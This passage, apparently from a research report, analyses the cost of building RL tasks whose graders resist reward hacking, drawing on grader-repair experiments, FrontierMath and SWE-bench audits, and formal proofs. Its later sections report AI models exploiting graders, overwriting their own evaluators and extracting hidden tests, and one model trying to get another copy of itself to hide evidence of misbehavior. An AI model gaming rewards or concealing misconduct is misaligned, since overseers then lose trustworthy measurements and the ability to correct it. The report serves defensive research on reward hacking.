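The table applies the one-fifth rule to each estimate. The last two columns show the most a developer should pay per task for a check that lowers the exploitable share from 25% to 10%, if exploitable tasks are worth nothing.

| Estimate | Compute per task | Limit for a $500 task | Limit for a $1 task |
|---|---|---|---|
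| Erdil and colleagues, five runs | $2,400 | $580 | $480 |
| Redwood Research, high end | $1,000 | $300 | $200 |
| Erdil and colleagues, one run | $480 | $196 | $96 |
| *MiMo-V2.6* settings, one pass | $31 | $106 | $6 |
| Redwood Research, low end | $10 | $102 | $2 |

The automatic repairs described earlier cost less than $5 per task in model fees, so they would nearly always be worth buying if they achieved such a drop. A $420 round of human review on every task would be worth the money only at Mechanize's highest estimate. The limit for a $500 task never falls below $100, because an exploitable task wastes at least the money spent building it. The limit for a $1 task depends almost entirely on the cost of compute.

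How many times a task can be reused also matters. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A task that the model masters in one run will not use five runs' worth of compute, although a new model may start again from a lower pass rate.

### Generated task sets

Tasks can cost about $1 because language models can now write them. According to *Terminal-Universe* (2026), builders of such task sets recover old states of real code repositories, modify working environments, or generate new ones from written specifications. In *SCALECUA* (2026), which covers tasks on a computer's graphical interface, each accepted task cost $0.93 to $1.01, including checking that its grader runs. Sharing environments among tasks can lower the cost further. The 100 environments in *CrossEnv* (2026) yielded 51,566 candidate tasks, and building the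 environments took about 4,000 tokens per candidate. At $15 per million tokens, that is six cents per candidate, excluding the cost of writing and checking the tasks.

*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the generated set from the earlier audits was built. One model drafts a task from a data-analysis notebook, or from a question and its accepted answer on a site such as Stack Overflow. Another writes the instruction, the environment, a reference solution and the tests. Software then confirms that every test fails before any work is done and passes after the reference solution runs. Since the same model writes the solution and the tests, both can rely on a convention that the instruction never mentions. A judge model therefore reviewed the tasks on which every attempt failed and removed 94 of them, about 2%, for design flaws.

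These checks mostly catch graders that are too strict. If some attempts pass a task, it doesn't go to the judge, so a weak test can stay in the set. The earlier audit found exploits in about one in six SETA tasks, but the human-written tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were not clearly safer. SETA's flaws seem harder to repair, judging by how many attacks still succeeded after the automatic repairs.

Some developers search for exploits as they produce tasks. In the pipeline for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), several agents attempt each new programming task, and a separate agent reviews the environment and their attempts for problems, including the risk of hacking. DeepSeek also monitors tasks whenever a new run uses them.

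Developers can also control the difficulty of generated sets. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a smooth gradient, with some tasks the model never solves yet, some it passes 5% of the time and some 30%, so that new tasks become learnable as the model improves. Shen and colleagues rewrote tasks to achieve this, making a task harder if their 8B model passed it more than half the time, easier if the model always failed but made some progress, and otherwise moving the task to a different setting. The median share of tests passed rose from 6% to 38% on the tasks they made easier and fell from 83% to 69% on those they made harder.

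They also changed the reward to the share of tests passed, plus a bonus for passing all of them. This raised the share of tasks with useful differences between attempts from 49% to 86%. But it also makes the grader less robust, because a model that fakes one test out of eight now gets partial reward.

If the allocation model includes a $1 generated task with an exploitable share of 25%, the choice between more tasks and better-checked tasks depends heavily on compute. At $2,400 of compute per task, $3 million buys 937 sound generated tasks, unchecked, or 900 sound hand-built tasks at $500 each plus $100 for checks. The hand-built tasks would be the better purchase if each taught the model 5% more. At $31 of compute per task, $3 million buys about 70,000 sound generated tasks or 4,300 sound hand-built ones, so each hand-built task would have to teach about 16 times as much. This assumes that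 the 70,000th generated task is as useful as the first, which is unlikely.

Shen and colleagues trained on only 560 of their 4,567 tasks because they lacked the compute for more, so generating more tasks would not have helped that run. Each task got up to 640 attempts, 16 in each of 40 passes. Qwen3-8B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.1% to 10.7%.

### Experiments on number and variety

Several experiments have varied the number of training environments. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tool-use tests rose from 18.4% without training environments to 38.5% with 1,978 of them. The gains were large up to 500 environments and smaller after that. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports steady improvement from 240 to 969 generated apps, but it tested models on other apps from the same generator, so the result is weak evidence about real software. In *EnvFactory* (2026), models improved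 as the number of environments went from 50 to 75 to 85. The last step brought a smaller gain but added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the step before, so it may not show the diminishing returns that the paper infers.

The variety of training problems seems to matter more than their number. Each environment in *RLVE* (2025) can generate unlimited problems, yet models trained on more environments did better on 50 kinds of environment they had never seen. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B generalized better to math tests after training on 20,000 synthetic programming problems of four types than after training on 25,000 real ones, which were less varied.

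Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, compared ways of enlarging a training set, mostly by fine-tuning models on recorded solutions. Adding more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping between about 32,000 and 100,000 examples. When they instead had a model rewrite 997 of the original problems into more than 21,000 versions, scores kept rising over the same range, by 7.7 points on a sample of SWE-bench Verified and 5.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. So variety helped even without new underlying problems. But with 100,000 examples, drawing on their 16 best sources gave lower scores than drawing on the best four or eight, probably because the additional sources were worse.

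They also ran eight reinforcement learning experiments that differed only in the source of the tasks. The average score on three benchmarks ranged from 14.1% to 21.7%, while repeated runs varied by about 2 points. The best source consisted of short Python functions with automatically generated tests. A good source therefore need not be expensive, which counts against the argument that labs should pay per task for quality.

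### Experiments on quality

Other experiments kept the tasks the same and improved the checking. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) started from generated web environments in which only 48.6% of tasks were feasible. Three rounds of automatic repair raised this to 90.7%, and further rounds added little. Small models learned poorly from the raw environments and much better from the repaired ones. By the break-even formula, such a repair is worth up to 87% of a task's other costs, compared with one-fifth for the assumed drop in exploitable tasks. However, the defects were tasks that no honest attempt could solve, so the result supports checking in general but doesn't show what exploit resistance is worth.

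*Agent World Model* (2026) trained models of three sizes with three graders: a model judge that read the attempt, code that inspected the resulting database, and a model judge that was given the code's findings. On a tool-use benchmark, the 8B model scored 55.5% with the judge alone, 60.0% with code alone and 65.9% with the combined grader. The combined grader was best or tied for best in every comparison across four measures. Code alone beat the judge alone on that benchmark for the two smaller models, but the judge did better on all four measures for the 14B model. According to the paper, code alone rejected correct work when the environment had small faults.

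*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards, based on experiments with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on questions in medicine, finance and law. Its medical questions come from HealthBench, where Mahmoud and colleagues found that their cheap judge did worse than their strong one. The results may differ because their cheap judge made more errors than the judges in *A Cheap Verifier*.

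Fu and colleagues report that their models kept improving as the number of programming environments grew, with no sign of leveling off, and that filtering environments by difficulty made training more efficient than using all of them. Both results come from fine-tuning on recorded solutions, where the model gets no reward it could learn to exploit.

None of these experiments varied the number of tasks and the share that were exploitable while holding total cost fixed. A developer could train one copy of a model on a large task set with its original graders and another copy on a smaller set with repaired graders. Both copies would have the same total budget for tasks, repairs and compute, and strong graders would then score both on new tasks. The result would depend on the model, because a small one may never find the exploits that would justify paying for repairs.

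## Whether exploit resistance costs more as tasks approach the frontier

A developer who trains a stronger model usually gives it harder tasks, and can use newer models to check those tasks. Each change affects the cost of a robust grader differently. Harder tasks take more expert time and leave fewer honest successes for training to reinforce, and stronger models find more exploits, but cheaper automated checking catches more faults before training starts. Studies often change two of these factors at once, so a rising error count doesn't by itself mean that harder tasks made graders more expensive.

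### Errors in expert-made task sets

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of unpublished math problems, which expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog implies the following counts. Tier 4 contains the research-level problems.

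| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the correction | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% |
| Share of faulty problems removed | 4% | 37% |

The hardest problems were no more likely than the others to contain errors, but Epoch AI removed a much larger share of their faulty problems. It didn't explain why in the changelog. One likely reason is that correcting a research-level problem can mean solving it again. At the earlier estimate of $6,800 to write and blind-solve such a problem, the seven removals wasted about $48,000 of work, or $1,100 for each remaining Tier 4 problem.

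Paying a second expert $3,400 per problem to solve all 350 problems blind would cost about $1.2 million. Doing this for only the flagged third would cost about $400,000 but would miss some of the errors that Epoch AI eventually addressed.

OpenAI's audits of programming tasks are harder to interpret, because the company chose which tasks to review. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which three experts had approved in 2024. OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve any of the 138 consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, but the audit did not cover the other 362.

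As models improve, a high share of the tasks they fail should be faulty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks have tests that no correct solution can pass. A model that solves half of the sound tasks fails 525 tasks, and about 10% of those are faulty. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails about 98, and half of those are faulty. A reviewer then has to read two tasks to find each fault instead of ten. So a stronger model makes overly strict graders easier to find, but a larger share of the tasks it still fails is useless for training. Reviewing failed tasks doesn't reveal graders that accept wrong work, because their tasks count as solved.

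OpenAI used models to choose which tasks people should review in SWE-bench Pro, the harder set it had recommended as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Model-based investigators, with a researcher making the final call, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the full set). Five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both figures leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

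If each review took half an hour at $120 an hour, the engineers' work on the Pro audit cost about $86,000, or $345 per broken task. The same assumptions give about $610 per broken task for the SWE-bench Verified audit. The Pro figure is lower mainly because 87% of the reviewed tasks were broken, compared with 59% in the Verified audit. OpenAI also says that better models have made such flaws easier to detect.

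The models were worse at finding the faults that matter most for exploits. Engineers chose weak test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the investigators chose it for 4.1%. Neither figure counts flaws in the environment. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

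### Model judges, harder problems and stronger solvers

Model judges make different mistakes when problems get harder than when solvers get stronger. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by having 15 models solve 4,444 problems and judge the solutions without seeing reference answers. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it, and a model's strength by how many problems it solved.

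On harder problems, judges rejected more right answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. With stronger solvers, judges caught far fewer wrong answers and accepted only slightly more right ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from the weakest solvers but 17% from the strongest. If the judge accepted 90% of right answers throughout, J (the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted) would fall from 0.58 to 0.07.

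A developer who trains a stronger model on harder problems gets both effects. A better judge is the usual remedy, but it helps unevenly. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with the judge's own problem-solving ability. That ability made little difference on easy problems, and on hard ones it helped only above a certain level. In some cases, with strong solvers or very hard problems, GPT-4o was no more useful than Qwen2.5-7B for filtering answers. So at the frontier, a moderately better judge may add to the cost of every rollout without improving the results.

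These results come from using 2024 and 2025 models to judge stored answers. They also don't apply to judges that compare an answer with a reference, which is a reason to pay an expert once for a reference answer rather than pay for a stronger judge on every rollout.

### Exploits when honest success is rare

A task can become more vulnerable to exploits without any change in its grader. Under the fixed ratio described earlier, if the exploit rate starts at 2%, exploits end up as about 6% of passes when the model solves the task 30% of the time, and 91% when it solves the task 0.2% of the time.

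If a model solves a task 2% of the time, keeping exploits at 6% of passes would require cutting the exploit rate from 2% to 0.13%, a fifteenfold reduction. On Terminal Bench, separate grading and up to 15 rounds of repair cut Claude Opus 5's exploit success rate without hints from 69.9% to 12.1%, a less than sixfold reduction, and the last rounds brought little further improvement. Those attackers had instructions to cheat, so the rate for a model in training could fall by a different factor. But a repair that is good enough for an easy task may be far from enough for a hard one. GRPO makes this worse because an exploit's advantage is largest when few other attempts in its group pass.

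Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested how difficulty affects hacking. The company trained Llama-3.2-1B to write short texts that met constraints such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. The model also earned a hidden bonus for including the word "silver", which was unrelated to the task. The table shows how many steps it took for half of the responses to contain the word under different rules for the visible reward.

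| Visible reward | Reward for the real task | Steps until half of responses contained the word |
|---|---|---|
| Only if every constraint is met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest constraint counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one constraint is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all constraints | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven constraints | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

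Hacking was slowest when the model could still make gradual progress on the real task. When all attempts get about the same visible reward, only the bonus distinguishes them, so training optimizes for the bonus.

The result for tasks that are too hard probably carries over to ordinary graders, but the result for easy tasks may not, because in this setup the word added reward on top of a perfect score. With a pass-or-fail grader, an exploit earns nothing extra on a task the model already solves every time.

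Prime Intellect also tried to block the exploit by forbidding the letter "v", which "silver" contains, but the model adopted the word anyway. The rule also excluded many ordinary words, so the visible reward stopped rising and the bonus became the main influence on training. A repair that rejects honest solutions could have a similar effect on a hard task, where such solutions are already rare. Telling the model not to write about metals also made it adopt the word sooner, after 41 steps instead of 64. These are short runs with a very small model, and the post gives one number per setting.

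Studies with more realistic exploits had similar results. Gupta and Joshi describe models that could overwrite their own evaluator. The models' early attempts failed and they stopped trying, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when reward for honest solutions was scarce. One model ended up hacking in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of problems. In a study of logic puzzles, one trained model listed the expected labels instead of finding the rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

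### One model, three measurements

The research organization METR estimates an AI model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ only in how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
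|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it found hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

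Every usable attempt at several of the most informative long tasks was a cheat, so discarding the cheating attempts left no data for those tasks. This fits the idea that exploits replace honest work on hard tasks, but results from one model can't separate the effect of task difficulty from that of the model's willingness to cheat. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks may also affect how often models cheat.

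The gap between 11 and 270 hours comes from not knowing which passes are real. Someone has to review the successful attempts before the score is usable, and longer attempts take longer to review. In training, the rewards for those attempts would already have changed the model by the time anyone reviewed them.

### Weaker models repairing graders against stronger ones

The best evidence that exploit resistance can stay cheap comes from experiments in which a weaker model repairs graders and stronger models then attack them. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna to repair Terminal Bench and SETA tasks and GPT-5.6-Terra for KernelBench. Three stronger models that had no part in the repairs attacked the graders before and after. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the original and final graders, so the change includes the effect of separate grading.

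| Attacker | Terminal Bench | KernelBench | SETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unhinted** | | | |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5 → 7.8 | 85.5 → 0.0 | 69.0 → 20.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 → 12.1 | 93.1 → 0.0 | 90.1 → 35.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 8.2 | 50.9 → 1.9 | 71.2 → 27.5 |
| **Grader-aware** | | | |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 82.4 → 49.3 | 95.6 → 62.9 | 80.6 → 66.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3 → 63.1 | 98.1 → 81.1 | 98.9 → 74.2 |
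| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3 → 40.2 | 64.2 → 44.0 | 92.9 → 71.8 |

Every exploit rate fell. Honest solve rates changed by no more than about two points on Terminal Bench and KernelBench, but fell by four to eight points on SETA. Opus 5's new attacks failed on 201 of the 295 tasks it had originally exploited without hints.

Much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing how the grader works. When attackers could read the grader's code, each one still exploited between 59% and 91% of the tasks in each set at least once in three attempts. Nobody has measured how close a model that can't read the code could get to those rates over a long training run.

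The KernelBench repairs by Zhong and colleagues that withstood Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 also came from a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash. The two studies show that a model can repair graders against a modestly stronger attacker for a few dollars per task, but not how the cost changes as the gap in ability grows. Opus 5 had the highest grader-aware success rate on all three sets, before and after the repairs, so an even stronger attacker would probably succeed more often.

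These experiments also left out the tasks nearest the frontier. The repair loop checks every change by having a model solve the task honestly, so Zeng and colleagues kept only tasks that Luna could solve. This check becomes expensive on hard tasks. At a 90% solve rate, one honest solution takes 1.1 attempts on average and costs about $1.24, using the earlier average of $1.12 per attempt. At a 2% solve rate, it takes 50 attempts on average and costs $56, so four accepted repairs would cost $224 in honest attempts alone. At $7.50 per attempt, the figure implied by the earlier 500,000-token forecast, those repairs would cost $1,500, more than the earlier budget of $1,440 for building the task by hand.

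A developer can instead replay stored solutions at little cost, but a frontier task may have only one, from its author. The over-strict KernelBench repairs passed because they were checked against a single solution. So repairing a frontier task requires many model attempts or more expert time, or else carries a higher risk of rejecting honest work.

### Cheaper models and better-behaved ones

Falling model prices would save little on the Terminal Bench repair loop, which cost $1.45 per task. A tenfold price cut would save about $1.30, compared with $420 for a round of human review. The saving would be much larger when a model judge has to read long attempts. In the earlier example, a large judge reading 200,000-token records cost $197 per task, so the same cut would save about $177.

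A fivefold cut in token prices leaves the cost per attempt unchanged if attempts grow from 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Spending any savings on more rounds of attack and repair with the same model would achieve little, because the success rate of unhinted attacks hardly fell after the fifth round. Lower prices are more useful if they let the developer use a stronger model.

Exploit resistance would also get cheaper if newer models cheated less, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Gupta and Joshi cite exploit rates between 0% and 22.3% for 13 frontier models on the same kind of tool-use tasks, so some current models cheat very little. But METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

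A low measured rate of misbehavior could also be misleading. METR says that if future models misbehaved much less, it might worry that they had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior.

A model's good behavior before training also does little to prevent exploits during training, as the run_tests experiments showed. Prime Intellect found no starting rate of a behavior low enough to be safe. On a simpler story-writing prompt, the word "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of responses before training and 47.7% after 100 steps with a bonus for using it. Lower starting rates only delayed the increase.

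### Formal proofs

Formal proof is the one kind of task whose grader doesn't get weaker as problems get harder. A model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Checking a proof usually takes far less computation than finding it. The kernel applies the same rules whether the theorem is a school exercise or an open problem, so a stronger model can't get a flawed step accepted.

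Lean's kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person or a model still has to translate the problem into Lean, and a mistranslated statement can be easier than the original, impossible to prove, or about something else. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines five widely used sets of Lean problems for such errors. In one problem, the formal version required that no number smaller than a sequence's period also be a period. Zero counts as a period in Lean, so the conditions contradicted each other, and a prover could derive anything from them.

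Automatic checks on 13 versions of the five sets, 10,318 entries in all, produced 4,833 findings. Many are probably false alarms, and the same problem can appear in several versions. On one set, a second review by a language model reduced the warnings from 427 to 277. For 398 findings, software could prove that the statement was impossible, empty of content, or otherwise unsound. Half of the 398 were in ProverBench, where statements declared as axioms could let a prover cite what it was supposed to prove.

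Faulty statements distort scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 impossible statements by hand. Two proving models had solved none of them before the corrections, and afterward one solved three and the other solved two. The provers' pass rates on an older set were lower after people repaired statements that were too weak. In training, impossible statements waste rollouts, and statements that are too weak reward the model for solving an easier problem.

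Checking statements by machine is cheap but unreliable. GPT-5.2 reviewed 92 problems for six kinds of mismatch for $6.86, or about 7.5 cents per problem. It found 91% of the known mismatches, but only 24% of its flags were right, so a reviewer would read about four flags for each real mismatch. At ten minutes per flag and $170 an hour, that review would cost about $118 per real mismatch. A set with fewer mismatches would have a larger share of false alarms.

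Translations into Lean are harder to check at the research frontier. Lean's library may not yet define the concepts a new problem needs, and nobody may know what a correct proof looks like. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how an AI system called Aristotle proved a mistranslated version of one of the Erdős problems, a well-known list of open questions in mathematics. The translation was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. This suggests a cheap screen in which a prover attempts every new statement and an expert checks any that are suspiciously easy to prove.

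The software around the kernel can also fail. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let some proofs appear to succeed without ordinary kernel checking, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek's prover relied on it. One update fixed this for every task, and Lean's developers have since released a stricter checking tool, so this part of the cost belongs to *F*.

Formal proof can also help grade ordinary math problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that takes the model's most common answer, translates the claim into Lean and tries to prove it. Models trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for models trained with the true answers, even though the system's verdicts had a precision of only 84.5%. The approach works only for claims that can be stated formally, which rules out most office work and medical advice.

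### Which costs rise and which fall

The cost of building a task, *b*, almost certainly rises with difficulty because experts need longer to write, solve and correct harder tasks. The size of the increase is uncertain because no published budget compares easy and hard tasks of the same kind, and the FrontierMath removals are only indirect evidence.

As tasks get harder, the cost of grading, *g*, stays low for proofs and for numerical answers with a reliable key. It probably rises for model judges without a reference answer, because a judge may have to be nearly able to solve a hard problem before it can grade solutions to it. Lower model prices reduce the cost, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

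Finding faults in graders is getting cheaper, and repairs shared across tasks cost less per task as task sets grow. Models can already repair many graders against stronger attackers for a few dollars. Repair costs more when the repairing model can rarely solve the task, because the cost of making sure the repaired grader still accepts honest solutions rises roughly in inverse proportion to the solve rate. Training also fails at a lower exploit rate on these tasks.

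No study has measured what the same repair process costs on tasks of different difficulty, or how that cost changes as both attackers and repairers improve. A developer could measure the first by repairing the graders for 100 tasks that its best model solves half the time and 100 that it solves 2% of the time. With four repairs per task, the honest attempts would cost about $900 for the easier group and $22,400 for the harder one. Strong attackers could then test whether the more expensive repairs protected the harder tasks equally well.
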